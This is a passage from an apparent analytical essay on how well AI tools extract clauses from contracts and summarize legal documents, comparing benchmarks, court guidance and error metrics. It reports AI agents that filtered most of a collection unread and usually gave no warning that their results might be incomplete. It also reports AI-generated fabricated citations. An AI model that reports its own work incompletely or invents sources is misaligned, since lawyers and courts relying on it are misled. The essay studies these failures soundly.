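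The subtraction also assumes that a lawyer would otherwise have done the work. A company with tens of thousands of contracts may never have had most of them read, so for many of them the alternative to an AI review is no review. A tool that finds seven out of ten clauses restricting a sale of the business would then be valuable even without a full check, provided the company knows that the tool misses the other three.

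People who cannot afford a lawyer may also have no alternative to using AI, but they are less able to spot a mistake. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzes 153 accounts on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models or asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts did not mention checking, though some people may have checked without saying so. Users who skip the check keep all the time they saved but also act on any errors.

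### Checking what a summary leaves out

The lawyer in the example can check the statements in the eight answers in nine minutes, but would have to read the contract itself to find anything the answers omit. The reader who replied to the Slaw rebuttal likewise wrote that checking for what AI omits is as much of a burden as checking what it includes.

An answer of "no clause" has no passage to link to, so checking every quotation the model returns would not uncover a missed clause. In *ContractEval*, GPT-4.1 answered "no clause" to about 58% of the questions, and roughly one in 27 of those answers was wrong. With about 40 questions per contract, that comes to an average of nearly one missed clause per contract.

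A keyword search might find the missing clause, but only if the lawyer can guess its wording. The reliable method is to read the whole contract, which takes about half an hour for one of average length in CUAD. One reading can check all the "no clause" answers, so extra questions add little time. But a lawyer who reads the whole contract has done most of the work that the tool was supposed to save. The tool still saves the time spent writing up the answers, and its answers may include something the lawyer overlooked.

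### What lawyers must verify

Courts hold lawyers responsible for work they sign, even if another person or an AI tool drafted it. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence in the courtroom* describes *Reddy v Saroya*, a 2025 appeal in Alberta in which a lawyer had hired a third party to draft a written argument. The draft included AI-generated references to nonexistent cases. The lawyer cited illness, a heavy workload and the holiday season, but the court held that a lawyer is ultimately responsible for submissions bearing their name.

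*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists an American Bar Association opinion and guidance from professional bodies in Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina. All of them direct lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before using it for clients.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) calls for less checking than Yuvaraj does, with the amount depending on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts does not necessarily have to review all of them by hand if the tool's summaries proved accurate in an earlier comparison on a smaller set.

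Sampling of this kind can detect omissions, because the lawyer reads the sampled contracts in full. It can also save a great deal of time, but it leaves some uncertainty. If a lawyer checks *n* randomly chosen contracts and finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of contracts with errors is approximately

3 / *n*

If a reviewer checks 60 contracts and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5%, or 500 contracts in a collection of 10,000. Reading 60 contracts of CUAD's average length takes about 31 hours, compared with more than 5,000 hours for the whole collection. The estimate holds only if the other contracts resemble the sample, so a tool tested on leases would have to be tested again on loan agreements.

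*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers continue to check AI output because the risks of sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation outweigh the burden of checking. Some still skip it. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (May 2026) reported that the international law firm Pinsent Masons gave the court invented citations in *Cork v Smith*, a London insolvency case. The firm then used AI to draft a letter explaining the error, and that letter was also inaccurate. As a result, the firm and three of its solicitors were referred to their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The American firm Sullivan & Cromwell also apologized to a judge over fabricated citations.

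These incidents involve invented citations, not summaries of documents that lawyers supplied, so they are weak evidence of how often such summaries are wrong. They may also make penalties seem more effective for summaries than they are. A judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, but if a contract summary omits an exception, the mistake may go unnoticed until the parties dispute that clause. A lawyer who worries only about sanctions therefore has less reason to check a summary than a citation.

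### Rules for judges

Judges also use AI to summarize documents, under rules that vary between court systems. Torys' *Is AI judging me?* reports that the first guidance for judges in England and Wales, issued in December 2023, listed summarizing among the tasks AI can help with but did not recommend AI for legal research and analysis. The judiciary later revised the guidance, a change that Savill, Vandercruyssen and Evans (2025) describe in *Judicial AI Guidance Update Shows Caution Still Prevails* as another cautious step. The revised version still permits summaries of large bodies of text, with a reminder that judges should take care that they are accurate.

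*VP Evans v HMRC*, a 2025 UK tax tribunal decision, shows one way of applying these rules. Judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used AI, mainly to summarize the documents in the case. He treated the summaries as first drafts and satisfied himself that they were accurate, and he did not use AI for legal research. The case was relatively safe for AI summaries because it was a procedural dispute decided on written submissions, so he did not have to assess whether a witness was honest. But he remained responsible for knowing what the documents contained, so it is unclear how much time he saved.

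In Canada, McNall might not have had to disclose this. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its AI guidelines on October 20, 2026. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that individual judges will not usually need to disclose their use of AI, just as they don't disclose help from law clerks or translation software. Courts must be open about which tools they use and how, and should be able to explain how they evaluated them. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. The first edition, from 2024, aimed to raise awareness of the risks, while the second encourages judges to use AI within set limits.

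A week after the guidelines came out, the legal ethics columnist Amy Salyzyn devoted a column, *Summarize This?* (2026), to their treatment of summarization, while crediting the council for its thoughtful work on AI.

Summarization is hard to separate from analysis, as the rules that Quebec's courts adopted in September 2026 illustrate. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, explains that Quebec judges may use generative AI to revise text they have written themselves and to locate information in a specified set of sources, but not to characterize or analyze facts, assess evidence, or draft their reasons. Under these rules, a judge could probably ask a tool to find every mention of a date in the case file. A summary of the evidence is more doubtful, because whoever writes it has to decide which facts matter, which is already a form of analysis.

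Policies at other Canadian bodies range from permitting AI use to prohibiting it. Mondaq reports that the Federal Court's interim principles of September 2025 allow AI to help process large volumes of information if a person verifies the results. According to Law360 Canada, British Columbia's Health Professions Review Board prohibits anyone from entering any of the case record into an AI tool, which rules out AI summaries of it. About two thirds of Canadian courts and tribunals have no policy on AI.

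One court that replied to a survey by Canadian Lawyer has a rule about AI-generated case summaries. Its law clerks may use the ones that the Canadian Legal Information Institute publishes to find their way around a decision, but they may not cite them directly. Adams would have people use an outline of a contract in much the same way.

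## What selection misses and what extra text costs

A tool that selects passages can miss a clause because the selector leaves it out or because the model overlooks it in the selected text. A model that receives the whole contract can miss a clause only by overlooking it, but it has much more text to search. Selection finds more clauses if the number the selector leaves out is smaller than the number of extra clauses the model would overlook when reading the whole contract.

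### How the losses multiply

Suppose a selector keeps the relevant clause 90% of the time, and the model extracts the clause 95% of the time when it receives it. The recall of the whole system is

.90 × .95 = .855

so the tool misses about one clause in seven, although each part looks reliable by itself. Some answers also need a definition from elsewhere in the contract. If the selector keeps the definition 90% of the time, independently of the clause, the tool has everything it needs and gets the answer right about 77% of the time:

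.90 × .90 × .95 ≈ .77

Treating the selection of a clause and its definition as independent is a simplification. If the definition shares few words with the question, the selector will keep it less often than the clause. If the definition and clause are close together, one long chunk may contain both, and the loss is smaller.

By the same figures, a model that reads the whole contract finds more clauses than this system if it extracts more than 85.5% of them, or more than 77% where a definition matters.

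Silva and Ren measured both factors for clauses on audit rights, license grants and caps on liability. Their selector kept 77% of the relevant passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final recall was 75%, so it extracted about 97% of what it received, and nearly all the loss came from the selector. The table compares selection with their two other methods, using the same style of prompt.

| Model | Text in each prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
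|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | As much as fits | .73 | .57 | .64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short stretches, covering everything | .56 | .79 | .66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Selected passages | .53 | .75 | .62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | As much as fits | .76 | .49 | .60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Short stretches, covering everything | .54 | .68 | .60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Selected passages | .69 | .62 | .65 |

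Both models found more clauses when given the selected passages than when given the longest prompts, even though the selector had discarded nearly a quarter of the relevant text. However, the selection method used a separate prompt for each clause type, while the others used one prompt for all three. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking about one type at a time.

Selection saved little money here. With Claude, it cost $0.033 per contract, compared with $0.040 for processing all the text in short stretches. None of the models matched a pipeline that Li, Guha and Nyarko built in 2023, in which a small trained filter discards irrelevant text and a fine-tuned RoBERTa processes the rest. Selection can evidently work very well when there are labeled contracts to train the filter.

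### Returning more passages

A selector can miss less of the relevant text by returning more text, but *LegalBench-RAG* (2024), a test of legal search, shows that this quickly becomes inefficient. The table gives its results on CUAD for a simple search that returns 500-character chunks.

| Chunks returned | Relevant text found | Returned text that was relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 9.3% |
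| 8 | 40.7% | 4.3% |
| 16 | 51.0% | 2.8% |
| 64 | 75.7% | 1.1% |

The search missed a quarter of the relevant text even when it returned 64 chunks, which together contain about 5,000 words, or two thirds of an average CUAD contract. The task was harder than searching one contract because the program also had to find the right document.

*StrucChunk* (2026) improves retrieval by dividing legal texts along their own sections instead of at a fixed length. Across the four collections in *LegalBench-RAG*, this roughly doubled the share of relevant text in the first eight chunks, to about 48%. But the top-ranked chunk contained more irrelevant text than with a simpler method, because a full section is longer than the words an expert marked as relevant. The paper's reason for accepting this is that a small fragment of a clause may lack the qualifications a model needs to interpret it. That seems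 the right choice for contracts.

### Why selected passages cannot prove that a clause is absent

One sentence is enough to show that a contract restricts assignment, but showing that it has no such restriction requires ruling out every sentence. If a model is given only 11 sentences of a 1,200-sentence contract and outputs "no clause", a restriction could still be in any of the other 1,189.

Suppose a lawyer asks 100 questions and the contracts contain a relevant clause for 30 of them, the same share as in *ContractEval*. For simplicity, assume the model never invents a clause. The table shows how many of its "no clause" answers would be wrong.

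| Method | Clauses missed | "No clause" answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contract, model extracts 95% | 1.5 | 71.5 | 2.1% |
| Selector keeps 90%, model extracts 95% | 4.35 | 74.35 | 5.9% |
| Selector keeps 90%, model extracts 100% | 3 | 73 | 4.1% |

In the last row, even a perfect model would get one in 24 of its "no clause" answers wrong, because the selector never gave it the evidence. The first row may make whole-contract reading look better than it is, since the share for GPT-4.1 was about 3.7% in the test by Liu and colleagues.

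Real selectors can do much worse than this example. In Preda's test, about a third of the clauses that GPT-5-mini reported as absent after a single search were in fact present. The share fell to about 16% when the model directed its own searches.

A tool could use selection first and read the whole contract only when the first answer is "no clause". In the example, about 74 of the 100 questions would need this second reading, so most of the saving would disappear. A lawyer looking for only a few common clauses, such as the governing law, would rarely need the second reading.

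Models that read everything can also misjudge whether an answer is present, usually by returning text that does not answer the question. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, scored absent clauses separately for a version of RoBERTa trained on CUAD. On the 102 test contracts, the model returned an answer for 1,335 (45.4%) of the 2,938 questions that had none. It produced about 300 passages per contract, nearly two thirds of them for questions with no answer. Tekin had set the model to aim for 90% recall, which encourages such errors, and newer models make fewer. The result still shows that high recall can come with a large amount of extra reading, which the recall figure does not reflect.

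### Box's test of better selection

The best evidence that selection can beat a longer prompt comes from Box, a company that sells online document storage and AI tools for document search and extraction. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) tests Box's extraction system on eight CUAD fields but names only seven: the document name, the parties, the agreement date, the effective date, the expiration date, the notice needed to stop a renewal, and the governing law. Most of these are among the easier CUAD categories.

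The system takes a list of fields, each with a name, a description and sometimes an expected type of answer, such as a date. It ranks the chunks of a contract and fills the available space with the highest-ranked ones. Han and Jalagam compared three ways of ranking the chunks.

The baseline ranks chunks by their cosine similarity to the fields. The second method, entity boosting, adds a program that recognizes names of people, organizations, dates and similar items. It works in four steps:

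1. The system matches each field to the kinds of entity that could answer it. "Parties", for example, calls for people and organizations.
2. It measures how similar each chunk is to the individual field and to the whole list of fields.
3. It counts the matching entities in each chunk, again for the individual field and for the whole list.
4. It combines the four resulting rankings by a weighted Borda count and reserves a minimum share of the space for each field.

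A Borda count gives points according to position. If there are *n* chunks, a chunk in place *r* receives *n* − *r* points from that ranking. Suppose a contract has 20 chunks and states on its first page that it "takes effect on the date of the last signature". The first page ranks 1st for similarity to "effective date" but 15th for the number of dates it contains. The signature page ranks 12th for similarity but 1st for dates. Using only these two rankings, with equal weights, the scores are

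first page: (20 − 1) + (20 − 15) = 24

signature page: (20 − 12) + (20 − 1) = 27

The model needs both pages to give the date. Ranking by similarity alone would have put 11 chunks ahead of the signature page, so that page might not have fit in the prompt.

The third method replaces these fixed weights with a re-ranker, a small neural network that learns which chunks contain the answer to a field. Its inputs include embeddings, keyword scores, entities, parts of speech, and the chunk's position and length. Han and Jalagam trained it on 10% of the CUAD contracts and set aside another 5% for testing.

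They also measured how well selection could work in principle, by adding the correct answer to the query before ranking the chunks. The table shows the main results.

| Model | Token limit | Selection | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Unicorn | 4,096 | Similarity | .66 |
| Text-Unicorn | 4,096 | Entity boosting | .74 |
| Text-Unicorn | 4,096 | Re-ranker | .76 |
| Text-Unicorn | 4,096 | Guided by the right answer | .94 |
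| Text-Unicorn | 8,192 | Similarity | .75 |
| Text-Unicorn | 8,192 | Re-ranker | .80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64,000 | Similarity | .77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8,192 | Entity boosting | .80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16,000 | Re-ranker | .82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16,000 | Guided by the right answer | .90 |

Text-Unicorn, an older Google model, scored .94 at 4,096 tokens when it had the right passages, so most of its errors in the other 4,096-token tests came from selection. That score is probably higher than the model could reach with any real selector. A query that contains the right date ranks chunks with that date above chunks with other dates, which removes text that might have misled the model.

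The Claude results are the most relevant to the dispute. Claude scored slightly higher with at most 8,192 selected tokens than with a limit of 64,000, which is enough for nearly every CUAD contract. If these results come from the same test contracts as the re-ranker's, there were about 25 contracts and 200 answers, and three points of F1 correspond to roughly six answers. An average CUAD contract has only about 10,300 tokens, so for a typical contract this test compared the whole document with up to about four fifths of it.

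Selection also improved results on Box's own collection of leases, but the scores were much lower. Han and Jalagam asked Gemini 1.5 Flash for more than 40 fields at once, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. F1 was .36 with similarity, .40 with entity boosting and .43 with the re-ranker. The token limit does not fully explain the drop, because it allows nearly 400 tokens per field, not far below the roughly 500 per field in the CUAD test at 4,096 tokens. Extracting 40 fields from a lease is closer to real work than extracting a few names and dates, and none of the three methods was accurate enough on the leases to use without a full check.

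Other parts of the system mattered as much as selection. On the leases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 rose from .39 to .48 when software forced its answers into a set structure, a larger gain than the seven points from re-ranking. The same change made no difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Studies comparing input methods therefore need to keep the output format the same.

All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy in long prompts. Box also has a commercial interest in showing that its selection methods work.

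### How irrelevant text affects newer models

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested how a model performs as more text is added to a prompt that always contains the right passage. They used 200 CUAD questions, each answered in a single chunk of about 100 words. The model had to extract the answer from that chunk, given either alone or with 4, 19 or 49 random chunks from the contracts. In a separate condition, the added chunks came from other contracts but closely resembled the right one.

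The score is an F1 based on the words that the model's answer shares with the expert's. The table gives it in percent.

| Chunks in the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 61.1 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 20 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 58.5 |
| 50 | 40.8 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 49.7 | 47.5 |
| 50, similar chunks | 29.1 | 40.5 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 37.2 |

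Going from one chunk to 50 random ones cut the average by 26.9 points. Fifty chunks of this size total about 5,000 words, shorter than an average CUAD contract and a tiny part of these models' context windows.

The drop would favor selection even if the selector made many mistakes. Suppose a selector passes on five chunks and the model scores zero whenever the right one is missing. To match the average score for all 50 chunks, the selector would have to keep the right chunk

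47.5 / 69.6 ≈ 68%

of the time. Silva and Ren's selector did better than that.

But the random chunks may have contained competing answers. If the question is which state's law governs the contract, a chunk from another contract may name a different state. The model then has two plausible answers, and only one is scored as correct. Gupta and colleagues describe excluding chunks that contain an answer of the same type, but only for the condition with similar chunks.

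CUAD's size gives a rough idea of how often rivals occur. It has about 320 clauses per type, and its contracts would divide into about 39,000 chunks of 100 words. On average, then, about one chunk in 120 contains a clause of a given type, and the chance that at least one of 49 random chunks does is

1 − (1 − 1/120)⁴⁹ ≈ .34

If a model returned the rival answer in half of those cases, the average score would fall by about 13 points. Rival answers could therefore explain around half of the drop, and possibly more, since the common clause types also account for most of the questions.

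The results with similar chunks are better evidence that extra text does harm by itself. Scores were even lower in that condition, although the researchers had removed every chunk that CUAD's annotators had marked as an answer of the same type. Some competing answers may remain, because the annotators missed some clauses. Even so, text that resembles the answer probably hurts scores most. A single contract contains less of it than 50 chunks chosen for their resemblance to the right one, but a good similarity search fills the prompt with such text, so selection may remove only the text that was harmless.

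Extra questions also lowered scores. With five chunks in the prompt, the average fell from 68.4 to 56.3 when the models also had to answer questions about the other chunks. The two Qwen3 models each lost more than 17 points, while GPT-5 lost 5 and Claude lost 8. A tool that asks 41 questions in one prompt may lose accuracy for this reason, whichever input method it uses.

The same study also found that models were less accurate when text was broken up. Gupta and colleagues gave five smaller open models invented math problems with other problems around them. Accuracy averaged 89.5% with the statements in order, 76.3% with the statements shuffled within each problem, and 55.1% with statements from different problems mixed together. A selector also separates contract statements that belong together and places them next to others, though the study tested math problems, not contracts.

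### Searching large collections

The same dispute arises over large collections, which a system can either search or read document by document. *MExAS* tests agents, models that can open files, write and run programs, and choose their next step. Its ten tasks, drawn from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine, each require finding every relevant document in a collection. On each task, every agent searched ten random halves of the collection. Only about 5% of the documents were relevant.

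The researchers also ran each agent on samples of 100 documents per task, half of them relevant. For further comparison, they had GPT-6-Luna, a cheaper and weaker model, read every document in one half of each collection. The table shows results for the CUAD task separately from the average across all ten tasks.

| System | CUAD recall | CUAD F1 | Ten-task recall | Ten-task F1 | Ten-task F1, small samples |
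|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 91.0 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.4 | 92.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.2 | 76.8 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 64.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 91.7 | 75.7 | 80.8 | 54.5 | not tested |

Across the ten tasks, the best F1 was 64.4%, compared with 93% to 94% on the small samples. The agents could usually recognize a relevant document when they read it, but they did not read most of them. The two GPT agents looked at a few documents, wrote rules to filter the rest, and returned whatever matched. When they did see most of a relevant document's text, they returned the document 91% of the time. As in the recall arithmetic, most of the loss occurred at the selection stage.

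The loss grew with the size of the collection. Average recall for GPT-6-Astra fell from 84.3% on a tenth of each collection to 53.1% on the full collection. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided most of this loss by dividing the documents among many copies of a smaller model, and its recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

That thoroughness was expensive. One run of all ten tasks cost $317 with Claude Opus 5.5, $173 with GPT-6-Astra and $36 with GPT-6.1-Sol. GPT-6-Luna read everything for $29 and found nearly as many relevant documents as Claude, but its average precision was only 43.5%, so more than half of what it returned counted as wrong. A stronger model could check that shortlist without reading the whole collection.

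The CUAD results do not fit this pattern well, because every system found about 91% of the clauses and reading everything had almost no advantage in recall. The task was easier than contract review, since each "document" was a clause that annotators had already cut out of a contract. The agents had to find, for example, all the governing-law clauses among about 4,150 clauses. They did not have to find a clause in the middle of irrelevant text, follow a cross-reference or recognize that a contract lacked a clause.

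The agents' F1 on CUAD was still well below the 99% they scored on the small sample. Much of that gap arises because a smaller share of the clauses in CUAD are relevant. Suppose a collection has 1,000 clauses, 50 of them relevant, and an agent finds 46 of those but wrongly returns 24 others. Its precision is 46/70, or 66%. If half of the clauses were relevant, as in the small sample, the same error rates would give a precision of about 97%.

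Another model, GPT-6.2-Sol, reviewed 100 of the CUAD clauses counted as wrong and judged that 59 did belong to the requested type but were mislabeled in the dataset. If that share is right, Claude Opus 5.5's precision on CUAD was above 90%, not 80%.

Selection also fails when a passage's wording gives few clues that it is relevant. In another legal task, the agents had to search excerpts from US court decisions for those that misstate what a cited case held. Their F1 was about 87% on a small sample, but in the large collection they found only 24% to 34% of the misstatements. GPT-6-Luna read every excerpt and found 56%. A governing-law clause usually contains the words "governed by", but a reader can tell an incorrect statement of a holding from a correct one only by reading the text around it.

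Lawyers also need to know whether a search was complete. In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT agents' final message included no warning that they might have missed something. In one of the other 16, the agent reported that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 warned that its results might be incomplete, and in 27 more it mentioned a limitation of its method. If an agent reports that no contract in a collection restricts a sale of the business, the lawyer should ask how many contracts it read.

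### What would settle the dispute

None of these experiments tests current models on the same contracts with and without selection, using the questions where the two methods should differ most. Silva and Ren and Box used older models. Gupta and colleagues mixed passages from different contracts, and *MExAS* used clauses that someone had already found. Hany and colleagues came closest, but asked only 18 questions about six agreements.

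A better test would ask each model the same question three times, with the whole contract, with the passages a selector chose, and with only the passages that lawyers had marked as necessary. Comparing the results for the marked and selected passages would measure the harm done by the selector, and comparing the results for the marked passages and the whole contract would measure the harm done by extra text. The number of questions per prompt and the form of the answers would have to stay the same throughout.

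The test should report a separate score for each of three kinds of question instead of one average. Scores on ordinary clauses would show whether extra text still distracts current models. Scores on questions that depend on a definition, schedule or exception elsewhere in the document would show how often selection leaves out that other passage. Scores on questions about absent clauses would show how far a lawyer can trust the system when it reports that a clause is missing.

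CUAD could supply the contracts, but its annotators marked clauses by type without recording which other provisions each one depends on. Lawyers would have to add those dependencies and correct the existing labels. The usual test set of 102 contracts is also too small to measure how well models recognize that each type of clause is absent. Tekin found that only nine of the 41 types have at least 30 contracts with the clause and 30 without it, and two types appear in every contract. With 30 contracts, one wrong answer changes the error rate by more than three percentage points. General models need no training on CUAD, so researchers could test them on all 510 contracts. However, models that encountered this public dataset during their training might score higher than they would on a client's documents.

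## How errors are measured and how often they occur

Summaries are harder to score than extracted clauses, because a document has no single correct summary.

### Why a wrong summary can score well

Suppose a human-written summary contains the sentence "The tenant may not assign the lease without consent", and a model's summary leaves out "not". The model's sentence has eight words, and all of them appear in the human's nine-word sentence:

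ROUGE-1 precision = 8/8 = 1.00

ROUGE-1 recall = 8/9 ≈ .89

F1 = 2 × (1.00 × .89) / (1.00 + .89) ≈ .94

The score is almost perfect, but the sentence means the opposite. A correct sentence in other words does far worse.

| Model's sentence | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant may assign the lease without consent. | .94 | .80 | Opposite |
| The landlord must approve any transfer of the tenancy. | .22 | .00 | Roughly the same |

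In a summary of several hundred words, one missing "not" would barely change the score. BERTScore gives credit for synonyms, so it would score the second sentence more fairly, but it could also fail to reflect the missing word because every other word still has a match.

Akter and colleagues surveyed 123 papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that about 95% of those proposing a method reported ROUGE. Xu and Ashley also reported it when they compared passage selection with GPT-4. Only 20% of studies in the survey added human evaluation, and only 9% of those used legal experts. No such evaluation covered more than 50 samples. The survey also cites a study that found ROUGE does not measure legal content precisely or completely.

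### Four kinds of error and how to find them

The table sorts errors into four kinds. The invented statute and the wrong sum come from *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024), a test of models that summarize court judgments. The wrong citation is an illustration from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal research tools.

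| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | A summary cites section 387 of the Indian Penal Code, which the judgment never mentions. | Search the document for each name and number. |
| Misstatement | A summary gives a sum as £4.5 million, but the judgment has US$2.5 million. | Compare the statement with the relevant passage. |
| Omission | A summary of a settled lawsuit leaves out the terms of the settlement. | Compare the summary with a list of what it should contain. |
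| Wrong source | An answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. | Open the cited source. |

Programs can catch many invented names and numbers. A score called NEPrec, short for named-entity precision, measures how many of a summary's names appear in the document:

NEPrec = names in the summary that occur in the document / all names in the summary

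NumPrec does the same for numbers. In one of the summaries that Deroy and colleagues examined, two women, "one Moroccan and one Tunisian", had sued the embassies of Sudan and Libya. Both were in fact from Morocco. If a program recognizes these four names and finds all but "Tunisian" in the judgment, NEPrec is 3/4. Like the Romanian name check, NEPrec would not detect a swap of the two embassies.

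SummaC, another automatic score, can catch some misstatements. It uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It checks each summary sentence against the document's sentences and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. It could detect the missing "not" in the lease example, which NEPrec and NumPrec would miss because that sentence has no names or numbers. Like a quotation check, it could still miss an exception stated elsewhere in the document.

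These three scores start from what the summary contains, so they cannot detect omissions. Akter and colleagues describe a method from Xu and Ashley that can detect them. GPT-4 writes questions and answers from a human-written summary, then tries to answer the same questions using only the model's summary. A question it cannot answer suggests that the model left something out. The method requires a human-written summary and misses anything that summary also omits.

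### Early tests on Indian and UK judgments

Deroy and colleagues tested models on 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments, averaging about 4,800 words, and 100 UK Supreme Court judgments, averaging about 14,500. The general models were GPT-3.5, the related Davinci model, GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2. The researchers also tested Legal-Pegasus and Legal-LED, two small summarization models trained on US legal texts. All of these models are several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the comparison of scoring methods is still useful.

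Across the general models and prompts, NEPrec ranged from .83 to .96 and NumPrec from .90 to .99. GPT-4 Turbo's best NEPrec on the Indian judgments was .942, so about one name in 17 had no match in the judgment. Some of these names may have been correct but written in a different form, since the score depends on how well a program recognizes names.

The researchers then compared several summaries with the judgments by hand and found errors in almost all of them. They concentrated on sentences with low scores and on names and numbers that had no match, so this result is not an error rate. In one Indian case, GPT-3.5 gave sums of 26,500 and 27,000 rupees, while the judgment had 29,500. The £4.5 million in the table came from Davinci, which probably mixed up the sum of US$2.5 million with clause 4.5 of a settlement deed. A program that searched the judgment only for "4.5" would have found the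 clause number and accepted the sum.

Legal-LED attributed an Indian decision to the "U.S. District Court for the District of Ludhiana", probably because it was trained on American documents. After the researchers fine-tuned it on Indian judgments, they no longer saw American courts in its summaries, and its SummaC score rose from .656 to .855.

They also tried telling the models not to hallucinate. For GPT-3.5 on the Indian judgments, NEPrec rose from .901 to .917, but the average number of names in a summary fell from 16.5 to 13.9. By these figures, the instruction removed about half an unsupported name per summary, along with about two names that were in the judgment. A model can therefore raise its accuracy score by including less, which reduces unsupported content but increases omissions.

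Another remedy replaced each name or number in the summary that did not appear in the judgment with the most similar one that did, as measured by embeddings. This changed 26,500 rupees to the correct 29,500, and NEPrec rose to .929. But the replacement tends to raise NEPrec whether or not it is correct. If the program substitutes the wrong person from the same case, the error becomes harder to find because the new name appears in the judgment.

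Three senior law students rated summaries of 25 judgments from each country on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced each summary. The table compares their ratings for the Indian judgments with the automatic scores.

| System | ROUGE-2 F1 | SummaC | Factuality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal-LED, fine-tuned on Indian judgments | .255 | .855 | 3.85 | 3.61 |
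| CaseSummarizer, copied sentences | .238 | 1.00 | 3.64 | 3.54 |
| Davinci, 1,024-word chunks | .195 | .635 | 3.49 | 3.46 |
| GPT-3.5, 1,024-word chunks | .186 | .573 | 3.46 | 3.34 |
| GPT-3.5, up to 8,192 words at once | .149 | .633 | 4.20 | 2.98 |

The system with the lowest ROUGE-2 score had the highest rating for factuality, and the same was true for the UK judgments. SummaC did not predict the factuality ratings well either. It gave copied sentences a perfect score, but the students rated them well below the summaries from the version of GPT-3.5 that could read most judgments whole. That version also had the lowest rating for informativeness, so it may have made fewer mistakes partly because it included less.

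### Gavel

A newer test focuses on omissions. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) evaluated 12 models on 100 US civil rights cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. The models had to summarize all the documents in a case, such as complaints, motions and rulings. The 14 documents in one 2025 case are together about as long as five novels. The test includes 20 cases at each of five lengths, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. The researchers compared the models' summaries with those on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website where legal experts spend one to four hours on each summary.

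The main score comes from a checklist of 26 items that experts had designed for an earlier test. They include the filing date, the parties, the remedy sought, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. The prompt defined the items, so the models knew what to include. Scoring takes four steps:

1. A language model acting as judge extracts the checklist facts from the expert's summary, with the text that supports each one.
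2. It does the same for the summary under test.
3. It compares the two lists. Where an item has a single value, a match earns 1 point, and a partial match, in which one version contains the other, earns half a point. Where an item has several values, such as a list of rulings, the judge pairs up those that match.
4. A program pools the values from all the items and calculates precision, recall and F1.

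Dou and colleagues also scored facts outside the checklist, such as whether the case is closed, and similarity of writing style. The overall score is

.9 × [(1 − *r*) × checklist + *r* × other facts] + .1 × style

where *r* is the share of the expert's summary that falls outside the checklist, 11% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1 on the checklist, 7.3 on other facts and 71.0 on style, for an overall score of about 55 out of 100, the best of the 12.

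The table gives the checklist results in percent for nine of the models. The expert summaries averaged 885 words.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Recall, shortest cases | Recall, longest cases | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.9 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 | 695 |
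| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 943 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.8 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 712 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 52.8 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 | 37.2 | 391 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.8 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 34.1 | 371 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.8 | 64.7 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 | 270 |

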